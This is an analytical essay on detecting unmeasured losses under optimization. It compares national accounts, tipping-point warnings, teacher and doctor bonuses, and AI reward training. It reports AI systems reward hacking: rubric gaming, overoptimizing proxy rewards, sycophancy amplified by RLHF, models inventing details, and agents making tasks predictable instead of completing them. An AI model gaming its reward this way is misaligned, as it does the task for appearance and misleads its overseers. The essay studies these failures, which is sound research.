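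Some AI training algorithms calculate something like a market price. Suppose a developer requires policy entropy to stay above a floor, and the algorithm adjusts an entropy bonus to keep it there. At the best achievable policy, the bonus equals the extra reward the model could earn if the developer lowered the floor by one unit. If the bonus has to rise from 0.01 to 0.05, the model now gives up five times as much reward for each unit of entropy it keeps.

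A developer could use this figure to detect growing pressure on entropy. Its use as a sign of hidden losses is an untested analogy, and Norgaard's objection applies fully, because the algorithm can calculate the figure only after somebody has decided to measure and protect entropy. The figure also measures the reward lost by preserving entropy, which may differ greatly from entropy's value to users.

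### Growth that the counted inputs don't explain

Growth accountants multiply the growth of each input by its share of total costs, add up the results and subtract the sum from output growth. The remainder, called *multifactor productivity*, is the residual that represented technology in the British savings tests. Growth accountants attribute it to greater efficiency, but it also includes the contribution of any resource the accounts leave out.

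Suppose output grows by 3% a year and labour and machines explain 2 percentage points. The accounts credit the remaining point to efficiency. But the country is also extracting more ore, whose use grows by 5% a year and makes up a tenth of costs:

| Percentage points of growth | Ore left out | Ore included |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and machines | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ore (0.1 × 5) | – | 0.5 |
| Left for efficiency | 1.0 | 0.5 |
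| **Output growth** | **3.0** | **3.0** |

Half of the apparent gain in efficiency came from using more ore. The example assumes that the accountants already had the right cost shares for labour and machines. If they had instead divided the ore's share between those two inputs, including the ore would also cut the contribution of labour and machines by a tenth, to 1.8 points. Efficiency would then account for 0.7 points.

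The latest official attempt at this correction, the OECD's *Environmentally Adjusted Multifactor Productivity*, covers 49 countries from 1996 to 2018. It adds 25 kinds of natural capital to the inputs, including fossil fuels, minerals, wild fish and flood protection from mangroves. It also adjusts output for emissions of 12 gases and pollutants.

After these adjustments, productivity explains about half of output growth in OECD countries and about a third in Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa as a group. The share varies more between individual countries, from more than 75% in Latvia, Japan and Slovenia to less than 15% in Brazil, Indonesia and Türkiye.

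Natural capital directly contributed only a small share of growth, even in countries known for mining. Its share was about 5.4% in Australia and 3% in Chile. If Australia's output grew by 3% a year, natural capital would account for 0.16 percentage points of that, a third of the ore's contribution in the example. Across all 49 countries, non-renewable resources contributed on average six times as much as renewable ones.

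Adjusted output grew faster than GDP in 33 of the 49 countries because their emissions fell. Conventional accounts probably understate productivity growth there, because they include the cost of reducing pollution but not the benefit of cleaner air.

These figures track changes in resource use, so they are a poor guide to how much is left. As the OECD explains, a contribution to growth of zero means that resource use was steady, not that the country used no resources. A mine that produces one tonne a year until it is empty therefore contributes nothing to measured growth before it closes. If a shrinking fish stock leads to smaller catches, its contribution is negative, and the country looks more efficient because it gets the same output from fewer fish.

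The accounts also value pollution by what it costs companies to reduce it, which can be much less than the harm it does. The OECD warns that its pollution prices may be biased because emissions and growth affect each other. The accounts leave out soil, fresh water and pollination, which remain in the residual along with anything else they omit.

A developer could make a similar calculation for a new training method. Suppose the method raises a model's mathematics score by 6 points, and extra computing power explains 4 of them. Some of the other 2 points may come from using up more entropy rather than from a better method. In the formula that Cui and colleagues fitted, with the constants from the earlier example (a = 20 and b = 60), a fall in entropy from 0.15 to 0.10 goes with a gain of 1.1 points, more than half of the remaining 2.

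This too is an analogy, not an established test. It has the same weakness as the national figures, since the calculation assumes that higher scores come from lost entropy. Jin and colleagues' model kept improving when they stopped its entropy from falling, so the formula can wrongly attribute gains to lost entropy. A large unexplained gain gives a developer a reason to look for a hidden loss, but a real improvement in the method would produce the same number.

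### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Some stocks shrink gradually for years and then collapse. The fishery that couldn't recover below 10,000 tonnes had a *tipping point*, a threshold beyond which a system moves by itself to a very different state. Ecologists have looked for signs that a system is near a tipping point, even when they don't know where the threshold is.

In theory, a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks, an effect called *critical slowing down*. A marble in a steep bowl rolls back quickly after a push. As the bowl gets flatter, the marble takes longer to return, and new pushes arrive before it has settled. Its position at one moment is then more like its position a moment earlier, and it wanders further from the centre.

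In the simplest model,

deviation next week = a × deviation this week + random shock,

where a is the share of a disturbance that remains after a week. The correlation between one week and the next, called lag-1 *autocorrelation*, equals a. The variance is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − a²:

| Share of a disturbance left after a week (autocorrelation) | Variance, if shocks have a variance of 1 |
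|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.3 |
| 0.80 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 |

According to *Learning from the past* (2024), Scheffer and colleagues proposed in 2009 monitoring these two statistics for signs of an approaching transition. The method is attractive because it requires only a record of the system's behaviour, with no model of how the system works.

The signal has worked in experiments. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes one in which ecologists added a predator to a lake to push it towards a sudden change, and used a neighbouring lake as a control. The warning signs appeared in the manipulated lake. Experimenters have also found them in laboratory populations of yeast and of cyanobacteria.

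But in all of these cases, the experimenters had good reason to think a tipping point was near. Someone monitoring an unfamiliar system needs to know how often the signal appears when nothing is wrong. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, estimated this rate using a simulated population heading for collapse, a laboratory population of water fleas, and an ice-core record of the approach to an ice age.

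For each record, they fitted one model of a stable system and another of a system nearing a tipping point, then simulated 500 new series from each. They tested how well a rising variance distinguished the two groups. They also tested a *likelihood* method, which asks which of the two models explains a series better:

| | Simulated population | Water fleas | Ice core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of readings | 40 | 16 | 121 |
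| Collapses caught with 5% false alarms: variance | 25% | 5% | 5.4% |
| Collapses caught with 5% false alarms: likelihood | 61% | 34% | 100% |
| False alarms when catching 90%: variance | 49% | 81% | 93% |
| False alarms when catching 90%: likelihood | 55% | 35% | 0% |

For the water fleas, variance caught 5% of collapses at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is no better than chance. Autocorrelation was also unreliable. In one simulated stable system, it rose strongly by chance, with a trend score of 0.7 on a scale where 1 means it never fell.

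Even the best of the variance results would be hard to use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems are heading for collapse. With a 25% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, an observer would get about 12 correct warnings and 48 false ones, and would miss 38 collapses. The test conditions were also favourable, because the simulated systems behaved as the theory assumes.

Not every system shows rising variance and autocorrelation before it collapses. Boettiger and colleagues describe models in which a population collapses after its variance has fallen, and others in which variance and autocorrelation rise but no collapse follows. A large outside shock, such as a fleet suddenly doubling its fishing, can also cause a collapse without warning. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) explains how the signs can reverse. If the system is pictured as a marble in a bowl,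 and the bowl gets narrower and steeper, the marble returns to the bottom faster and wanders less, but a smaller push can knock it out. Variance and autocorrelation then both fall before the change. An observer who doesn't know which kind of system this is can't tell whether a rise or a fall is the warning sign.

Monitoring can also miss the warning signs if it tracks the wrong variable. In one fish model with juveniles, adults and predators, the signs appeared only in the number of juveniles, and only when the random shocks affected juveniles alone.

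Critical slowing down has a more basic limitation as a sign of drawdown, because a drawdown can start without a tipping point. The recommender system that traded away diversity and well-being had a drawdown onset and a net-loss point, but no tipping point. Its total value rose and fell smoothly, so there was no reason to expect its recovery to slow down at either point. Critical slowing down might warn of a sudden collapse late in a drawdown, but there is no reason to expect it at the start.

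### Tests on neural networks

At least one study has tried these statistics on a neural network. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to do modular addition. The training loss sometimes jumped suddenly. They tested 21 statistics for warning of these jumps, choosing the thresholds on one set of runs and testing them on another with 23 jumps. A warning counted if it came within the 500 training steps before a jump. Some of the results were:

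| Statistic | Record used | Jumps caught | False alarms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of successive residuals | Size of the weights | 23 | 2.34 |
| Detrended standard deviation | Loss | 22 | 2.44 |
| Roughness | Loss | 23 | 2.44 |
| Lowest recent loss | Loss | 23 | 2.34 |
| Largest attention score | Attention | 4 | 1.70 |

The roughness result fits the theory best. Roughness is the typical step-to-step change divided by the overall spread of the series, and low values triggered the alarm. In a long series without a trend, roughness squared equals 2 × (1 − autocorrelation), so low roughness means high autocorrelation. But a steady downward trend in the loss would also lower it. The lowest recent loss gave just as good a warning without measuring recovery, so the experiment doesn't show that slowing down preceded the jumps.

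These results are much better than those of Boettiger and Hastings, probably in part because the researchers had far more data. Each warning used a window of 500 readings, compared with 16 for the water fleas, and the researchers could set their thresholds on runs where they had already seen jumps. But a jump in the loss is a visible fault in a quantity the developers were already recording, and the experiment didn't involve a reward or a hidden loss of quality.

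Other work has found early signs of a change for the better. Small networks sometimes memorize their training examples and only much later, suddenly, learn the general rule, which researchers call *grokking*. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, gave a network two batches of examples in both orders and measured how much the order affected the result. In every run where a rise in this difference was detectable, it came before grokking. The difference measures the curvature of the training problem, not the speed of recovery, but the finding suggests that sudden changes in a network can have precursors that don't show up in test accuracy.

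Researchers disagree about whether harmful changes in training behave like tipping points. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025) describes one such change as a sharp shift between states. Image-generating networks trained on their own output over many generations eventually produced images so poor that a classifier trained on them did no better than chance. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues that losses of output diversity are a kind of abrupt transition that shows no slowing down beforehand. That seems too sweeping as a general claim about abrupt change, since the lake and yeast populations slowed down before they changed abruptly, but it may well be right about particular kinds of training.

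Some warnings appear in a model's behaviour and don't depend on slower recovery. *What Broke & Why* reports that in several training runs, an AI agent's strategy changed about fifteen steps before its reward collapsed. The book suggests saving the model and intervening when the agent takes more than about 1.5 times its usual number of turns per task. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), researchers rewarded agents for predicting what would happen next, and the agents learned to make their tasks predictable instead of completing them. An alarm based on falling entropy, near-perfect predictions and very long episodes detected three new collapses 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead. It raised at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs.

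These rules target a particular failure that the researchers had already seen, so they are closer to reward-hacking detectors than to a general warning. Three collapses are also too few to show how reliable the alarm is. Its lead times varied more than fivefold. The researchers predicted that smaller models would collapse first, but an 8-billion-parameter model collapsed before one with 4 billion.

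Nobody appears to have published a test of whether rising autocorrelation or variance warns of hidden losses in reward training. Developers could run a better test than most ecologists can. In theory, both statistics describe many copies of the same system at one moment, but ecologists usually have only one system, such as a lake, and must average over time instead. A developer can train twenty copies from the same checkpoint and measure how far apart they are at every step. The developer can also disturb one copy, for example by briefly training it on different data, and measure how long its calibration takes to match the others again.

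The results might still be hard to interpret. The theory describes a system that stays near an equilibrium while conditions slowly change, but a model in training may have no equilibrium to return to, because the algorithm keeps pushing it towards higher reward. Its variance may also fall simply because training has made its choices more uniform, and the fall would then be a symptom of the loss of unmeasured value.

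## Forecasting which unmeasured qualities will lose effort

Falling catch rates and slow recovery can reveal a loss only after it has begun. Economists who study pay try to predict, before anyone starts work, which parts of a job people will neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach only what the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

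### When a bonus takes effort from other tasks

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and does some work on each even without a bonus. A bonus for one task can reduce or increase effort on the others. If time spent on basic skills makes it more tiring for a teacher to teach thinking skills as well, the two tasks are *substitutes*, and a bonus for basic skills reduces effort on thinking skills. If it makes thinking skills easier to teach, the tasks are *complements*, and the bonus raises effort on both.

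Suppose a school can test only basic skills, and the test is perfectly accurate. The best bonus per unit of basic skills is then

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are what another unit of basic and of thinking skills is worth to the school. C₁₂ and C₂₂ are how much another unit of each raises the teacher's cost of adding to thinking skills. Their ratio is the amount of thinking skills lost for each unit of basic skills gained. If B₁ is 3 and B₂ is 4, the best bonus varies widely:

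| Effect of one more unit of basic skills on thinking skills | Best bonus |
|---|---|
| Falls by 1 | −1 |
| Falls by 0.5 | 1 |
| No effect | 3 |
| Rises by 0.5 | 5 |

In the extreme case, the worker cares only about total effort, not how it is divided among tasks. Even a tiny bonus for a measured task then leads the worker to put no effort into an unmeasured one. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. The builder might save time by taking less care over details.

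Workers may also neglect the upkeep of assets. Those paid a fixed amount per item may wear out their employer's machines, whereas contractors who own their machines have a reason to maintain them.

### The distortion index

Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang apply this model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. An AI system divides a fixed budget of effort, such as computation, among several qualities of its output, with diminishing returns on each. Each quality has a true weight, set by the designer, and a weight in the reward, which is zero if the quality isn't scored. The gap parameter λ runs from 0, where behaviour follows the designer's objective, to 1, where it follows only the reward. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation.

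Each quality then has a *distortion index*:

D = λ × (reward weight ÷ true weight) + (1 − λ).

For an unscored quality, the first term disappears and D is 1 − λ.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and a designer values accuracy, clarity and candour equally, but the reward does not:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward weight | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distortion index | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
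| Share of effort | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| Ideal share | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The shares follow from assuming that each quality grows with the square root of effort, so doubling a quality takes four times the effort. Effort then splits in proportion to the squares of the indices, 1.69 to 0.49 to 0.16. Candour gets about a fifth of its ideal effort, but total value is only 9% below the ideal because of diminishing returns. With λ at 0.9, candour gets less than 1% of the effort and total value is 22% below the ideal. With λ at 1, candour gets nothing, which matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that unmeasured attributes fall to their minimum.

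Wang and Huang also claim that a scored quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below. This is wrong, because the split of effort depends on how the indices compare. With reward weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the indices are 0.94, 0.46 and 0.40. All are below 1, yet accuracy gets 70% of the effort. Ranking the qualities by index is safer, at least when they are equally valuable and respond to effort in the same way.

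But the index can't rank the unscored qualities against each other, since they all get 1 − λ. If the reward ignored both candour and originality, for example, they would have the same index value.

### Do qualities really compete?

When the budget is fixed, effort put into one quality is unavailable for the others. Wang and Huang accept that some qualities improve together, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, but they still expect unscored qualities to get too little effort.

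Recent experiments have used *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a grader checks, as the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes trained models that beat the original model on the rubric but lost to it when judges compared the answers as a whole. The rubrics left out qualities such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) shows that listed qualities can suffer too. The total reward kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated and the score for conciseness fell.

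Other results fit the idea of a fixed budget of effort less well. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports a training method that raised safety scores above the original model's, although its reward didn't target safety. In *RUBAS* (2026), researchers trained AI agents with and without a reward for safe responses. Removing that reward lowered the safety score by 12 points, to 72.1%, but left usefulness almost unchanged. If safety and usefulness drew on the same limited effort, usefulness should have improved, unless it was already near its limit. So a developer can't assume that leaving a quality out of the reward will reduce it, or that adding it back will make other qualities much worse.

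### Does coverage shrink as agents gain tools?

Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse when an AI agent can use tools such as a search engine or a calendar. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, such as whether the agent used it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds at least one more, such as whether the agent passed the right search results to the calendar. If a fixed fraction α of all pairs interact, an agent with T tools has at least

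T + α × T(T − 1) ÷ 2

qualities to check. The number grows roughly with the square of T. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero.

The conclusion depends on α staying fixed. Suppose developers can afford one check per tool:

| Tools | Qualities if a fifth of pairs interact | Share covered | Qualities if each tool interacts with two others | Share covered |
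|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 53% | 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9% | 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1% | 2,000 | 50% |

In the second column, each tool in a 1,000-tool agent interacts with about 200 others, which seems unlikely for most collections of tools. Wang and Huang defend their assumption by saying that combining tools would be pointless if α were zero. That is true, but α can shrink as the collection grows while every tool keeps a few useful partners. On the other hand, they count only pairs, and some failures may need three or more tools.

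Lower coverage also does not always mean more distortion, although Wang and Huang treat it as proved that it does. Suppose the reward in the earlier example covers only clarity, with a weight of 0.5. The indices are then 0.7 for clarity and 0.4 for the other two qualities, and total value is 96% of the ideal. Adding accuracy with a weight of 1.5 raises coverage from one quality to two but lowers total value to 91% of the ideal. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage works for a similar reason, since it leaves all tasks equally unrewarded.

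Wang and Huang's model suggests that a single judgement of the agent's whole performance could cover every quality, although they say it can't because one number gives the agent feedback in only one dimension. In the model, if that number is the sum of all the qualities, weighted as the designer weights them, every index is 1 and there is no distortion. The harder problem is finding a judge who notices every quality.

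The paper proposes a good test, which is to give the same model more and more tools and see whether its unscored qualities deteriorate. It contains no experiments.

### Turning the index into software

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a free software library for examining reward models. One of its functions computes a "distortion index" based on Wang and Huang's paper, but measures something different. The user lists some qualities and supplies *probes*, which are pairs of better and worse answers, for each. The reward model scores both answers, and the library rescales the gaps between them so that the largest counts as 1 and the smallest as 0. It then calculates

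coverage = 1 − (1 − gap₁) × (1 − gap₂) × …

and an index equal to 1 minus the quality's coverage divided by the highest coverage of any quality.

For example, suppose the rescaled gaps are 1 and 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 and 0 for safety, and the user has no probes for honesty. Coverage is then 1 for helpfulness, 0.5 for safety and 0 for honesty, so their indices are 0, 0.5 and 1. A high index is therefore a warning here, whereas a low one is a warning in Wang and Huang's version. The calculation uses neither λ nor the true weights, and it doesn't estimate reward weights in Wang and Huang's sense.

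The index also depends heavily on the user's choice of probes. Two more safety probes with gaps of 0.5 would cut the safety index from 0.5 to 0.125 without any change to the reward model. An example on the *reward-lens* page on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, flags honesty as likely to suffer only because the user supplied no honesty probes, though the reward model might reward honesty strongly. For agents with tools, the library also multiplies the index by a rule-of-thumb factor and caps the result at 1. With ten tools the factor is about 6.6, so every quality that starts above about 0.15 gets the same maximum warning.

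Other functions in the library come closer to estimating which qualities a reward model rewards. One compares the model's scores for two versions of an answer that differ in a single respect, such as flattering agreement instead of an honest correction. Another shifts the model's internal state in a direction associated with a concept and records how the score changes. On one widely available reward model, flattery lowered the score, but shifting the internal state in the direction for agreement raised it. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalizes flattery, which may be right, although the flattery test used only two pairs of answers. The results also mean that the estimated reward weight for "agreement" could be positive or negative, depending on how a developer defines it.

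### Has anyone checked the forecasts?

Nobody appears to have tested either version of the index against a training run. Nadaf proposes leaving one quality out of a reward model's training, using the index to predict what will get worse, and then training a language model to check the prediction.

The closest existing experiment is *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, in which Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models from the Qwen and Llama families against two reward models, one from each family. Both reward models were about 80% accurate at picking the better of two answers, and neither checked facts. The researchers then asked the trained models ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist:

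| | Invented details: Qwen, Llama | Left factual questions unanswered: Qwen, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83%, 95% | 10%, 21% |
| Trained on the Qwen reward model | 97%, 100% | 10%, 10% |
| Trained on the Llama reward model | 17%, 30% | 67%, 98% |

A developer could have predicted the first result, because the Qwen reward model scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty even on answers from before training. The second result was harder to predict, because the Llama reward model scored the two about equally on the untrained Qwen model's answers. It gave higher scores for avoiding the question only on answers from after training.

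By contrast, training hardly changed sycophancy, or how often the models adopted a user's wrong suggestion, even though neither reward model penalized it. The models already adopted some wrong suggestions before training.

### A shortfall is not a fall

The sycophancy result shows the main limit of using Wang and Huang's index to forecast drawdown. The index compares a trained model with an ideal one, not with the same model before training. In the worked example, candour ends up with 7% of the effort, which would be an increase if the untrained model had given it 5%. Even if its share had fallen from 33%, candour would get slightly more effort than before if training had also increased the total effort fivefold.

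Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a forecast of the change itself. They assume that training finds the best balance between reward and a KL penalty with weight β. For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, their result implies

odds after = odds before × (average e^(reward/β) with the behaviour ÷ average without it),

where both averages come from the starting model's answers. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, β is 1, and agreeing earns a reward of 1 while correcting the mistake earns 0. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so the model will agree about 40% of the time. If both answers earned the same reward, the rate would stay at 20%.

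The test of the predicted direction used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Public reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction on roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This tests selection among answers, not training, but a model was also more sycophantic after reward training than before.

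The method is more practical for predicting drawdown because it needs neither λ nor true weights. It still depends on the starting model's answers, so it would probably have missed most of the Llama reward model's effect on invention. Rare answers with very high rewards can also reverse a prediction based on average scores.

The forecast also can't show whether a predicted fall matters, because that depends on the true weights. These are as hard to find as shadow prices, and changing them can reverse the conclusion drawn from the index. If clarity's true weight in the worked example were 0.25 instead of 1, its index would be 1.6 instead of 0.7, and it would be getting more effort than the designer wanted.

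Like stock accounts, both methods need someone to name the quality first. Once developers can also recognize it in an answer, they can audit it directly during training, which is more reliable than forecasting.

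## Measures kept out of the objective

A direct audit compares the rewarded score with a held-out measure. If the rewarded score rises by 10 points and a separate test of the same skill rises by only 4, the other 6 points are probably specific to the rewarded test. Education researchers have made this comparison since at least the early 1990s. Health researchers have used a similar comparison to find out what doctors neglect when they earn bonuses for other work.

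### Telling inflation from drawdown

Two measures of the same quality can show that a score is inflated, but not that anything has been lost. To detect drawdown, an observer also has to measure neighbouring qualities, which compete with the rewarded one for time or effort. Suppose an outside researcher had given a new mathematics test and a music test at the three schools whose mathematics results rose by ten points:

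| | Exam | New mathematics test | Music test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better textbooks | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Hours moved from music | +10 | +10 | −8 |
| Leaked exam | +10 | 0 | 0 |

The new mathematics test shows the inflation at the school with the leaked exam. At the school that moved hours from music to mathematics, the new test matches the exam results, and only the music test shows the drawdown. A school that used its music lessons to drill old exam papers would probably show both inflation and drawdown.

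To find out whether the extra mathematics lessons caused the fall in music results, the researcher would need results from similar schools that had kept their timetables, or a record of how music results were changing beforehand. Scores on two mathematics tests can also differ because the tests cover different topics. If the exam covers arithmetic and the new test mostly covers geometry, the pupils may really have become better at arithmetic.

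### High-stakes tests in Texas and Chicago

In the 1990s, scores on the Texas state exam rose so quickly that people called it the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the exam to graduate, and the results counted in teachers' and principals' appraisals and sometimes affected their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton et al., 2000) compared these gains with Texas's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of pupils across the country and has no consequences for them or their schools.

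Dividing each change in the average score by the standard deviation of pupils' scores puts the two tests on a common scale. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth graders gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state exam but only 0.13 on NAEP, so about 40% of the gain carried over. Black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49 on the state exam and 0.15 on NAEP. The gap between white and black pupils shrank substantially on the state exam but grew slightly on NAEP.

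Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texan schools, a few weeks after the state exam. The results depended on whether they compared pupils or whole schools:

| Correlation between | Pupils | School averages |
|---|---|---|
| State mathematics exam and separate mathematics test | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Separate mathematics test and separate science test | 0.55 | 0.78 |
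| State mathematics exam and state reading exam | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Pupils who did well on the state exam tended to do well on the separate tests, but a school's average on the state exam did not help predict its average on the separate tests (the correlation was 0.02). This could happen if some schools prepared their pupils for the exam much more intensively than others. With only 20 schools, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.46. But results on the separate tests agreed well with each other at the same 20 schools, so the small sample probably isn't the whole explanation.

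The researchers don't know why the two sets of scores diverged, but they suspect narrow preparation, because Texas published its questions after each exam and the next year's questions looked much the same. They didn't examine how the content of the two tests differed, and their mathematics comparison used different years for each test. Results on NAEP, the held-out measure, were also open to interpretation. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts that another team at the same institute, RAND, had just celebrated Texas's progress on NAEP. That team adjusted for pupils' backgrounds and compared states, while Klein's team compared the sizes of the gains on the two tests.

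From 1996–97, Chicago pupils in three grades had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up, and staff at low-scoring schools risked dismissal or reassignment. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) used individual pupils' records going back to 1990 to project how scores would have changed without the policy. Actual scores rose well above the projection and faster than in other large Midwestern cities. Scores on a low-stakes state test showed no comparable jump.

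Jacob then looked at which questions pupils had started getting right. In mathematics, they improved most in computation and number concepts, which the Iowa test emphasizes, and little if at all in estimation, interpreting data and solving multi-step problems. In reading, they improved most on questions near the end of the test, which suggests that they were trying harder for longer. Pupils had learned some arithmetic, but the score exaggerated their progress in mathematics as a whole, which it was supposed to represent. Much of the gap was therefore different from the inflation that a leaked exam would cause.

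The evidence of drawdown is weaker. Science and social studies scores rose much more slowly than mathematics and reading scores, but they still rose. Jacob also cites Koretz and Barron's survey in Kentucky, which found that primary teachers had moved time between mathematics and science to match the subject the state tested in each grade. This is direct evidence of teachers shifting effort, but not of how much their pupils lost.

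Researchers sometimes check a high-stakes test by correlating schools' gains on it with their gains on a low-stakes one. In Florida, this correlation was very strong. But a correlation can't detect inflation that is the same at every school. If practice with the exam format raised every school's high-stakes score by 5 points, the correlation would not change, so researchers also need to compare the sizes of the gains on the two tests.

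### Bonuses for British family doctors

In 2004, the UK began tying up to a quarter of family doctors' income to quality-of-care targets. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues studied what happened to care that earned no bonus. They used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 practices to track 42 activities, 23 that earned a bonus and 19 that did not. For each activity, they projected the trend from the three years up to 2002–03 and compared it with what doctors actually did.

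In the first year, 22 of the 23 paid activities rose above their projections, some by more than 30 percentage points. Unpaid activities stayed on trend overall. By the third year, unpaid measurements, such as checking cholesterol in patients with narrowed leg arteries, were 5.6% lower than projected. Unpaid prescribing also fell short, though results varied a lot between treatments.

An auditor who saw only the first year's results would have found nothing wrong. A smaller study even found signs that the bonuses had improved some care that didn't earn them in that year, when that care was for the same illnesses as the care that did.

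Care that earned no bonus didn't get worse in absolute terms. The share of patients with narrowed leg arteries who had a cholesterol check rose from 31% in 2002–03 to 54% in 2006–07, but the earlier trend pointed to about 64%. Whether this shortfall counts as drawdown depends on whether the trend would have continued. The scheme began everywhere at once, so the researchers had no comparison group. Trends often slow as rates approach 100%, and six of the 23 paid activities also fell below their projections, even though bonuses rewarded doctors for them. Some of the shortfall in care without bonuses may therefore be unrelated to the scheme.

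Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, combined the research on the scheme, including what happened when the government stopped paying for some activities. The figures are median differences from the earlier trend, in percentage points:

| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus introduced | +6.1 | +0.7 |
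| Never a bonus | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Bonus withdrawn | −10.7 | −12.8 |

After three years, little of the improvement in paid care remained, and unpaid care was slightly below trend. The middle row comes from a single paper with 19 unpaid indicators, apparently Doran's, so it isn't independent confirmation. The bottom row suggests another test for inflation, which is to stop rewarding a measure and see how quickly it drops. But Ho and colleagues note that doctors may have stopped recording some care that they still provided.

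Changes in record-keeping could also explain some of the early gains. Five of the six largest increases that Doran and colleagues found were in noting whether patients smoked, which takes a doctor a few seconds. To check whether such changes distorted their results, they compared activities that practices recorded themselves with those that laboratories recorded, and found no consistent difference. This check is easy and useful wherever somebody with no stake in the score keeps a separate record.

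### Gold rewards

AI researchers can run a similar test without people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They optimized language models against each proxy and tracked the gold reward, which was not part of the objective.

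They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of KL divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d × (α − β × log d)

Here, α determines how fast the gold reward first rises, and β determines how strongly it then curves downward. Both depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit the results when they tried 60,000.

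Suppose α is 1, β is 0.25, and the proxy's own score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. Under best-of-n, the scores would be:

| d | KL divergence | Proxy | Gold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.6 | 0.75 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.8 | 0.00 | 4.80 |

The gold reward peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers per question. If the gold reward counts everything of value, this peak is the net-loss point. The gap opens much earlier, while more optimization still helps, so a developer who stopped at d = 1 because of the gap would give up a quarter of the possible improvement. To find the net-loss point, the developer has to look for a fall in the held-out measure itself. The bottom row would take about 24 million answers per question, so a developer using best-of-n would never get that far.

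Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more data generally led to higher gold rewards, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but didn't over-optimize more. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold reward available at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

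The experiment can't separate inflation from drawdown. The gold reward is a single number, so a lower score could mean that the answers lost a valued quality or that they contained more of something the proxy overrates. Unlike in real training, the proxies learned from the gold model's choices, so careless or biased human raters couldn't make the proxies disagree with it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The held-out measure was how often GPT-4 rated the trained model's answer above one from the dataset. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. So a developer can't avoid over-optimization just by doing without a reward model.

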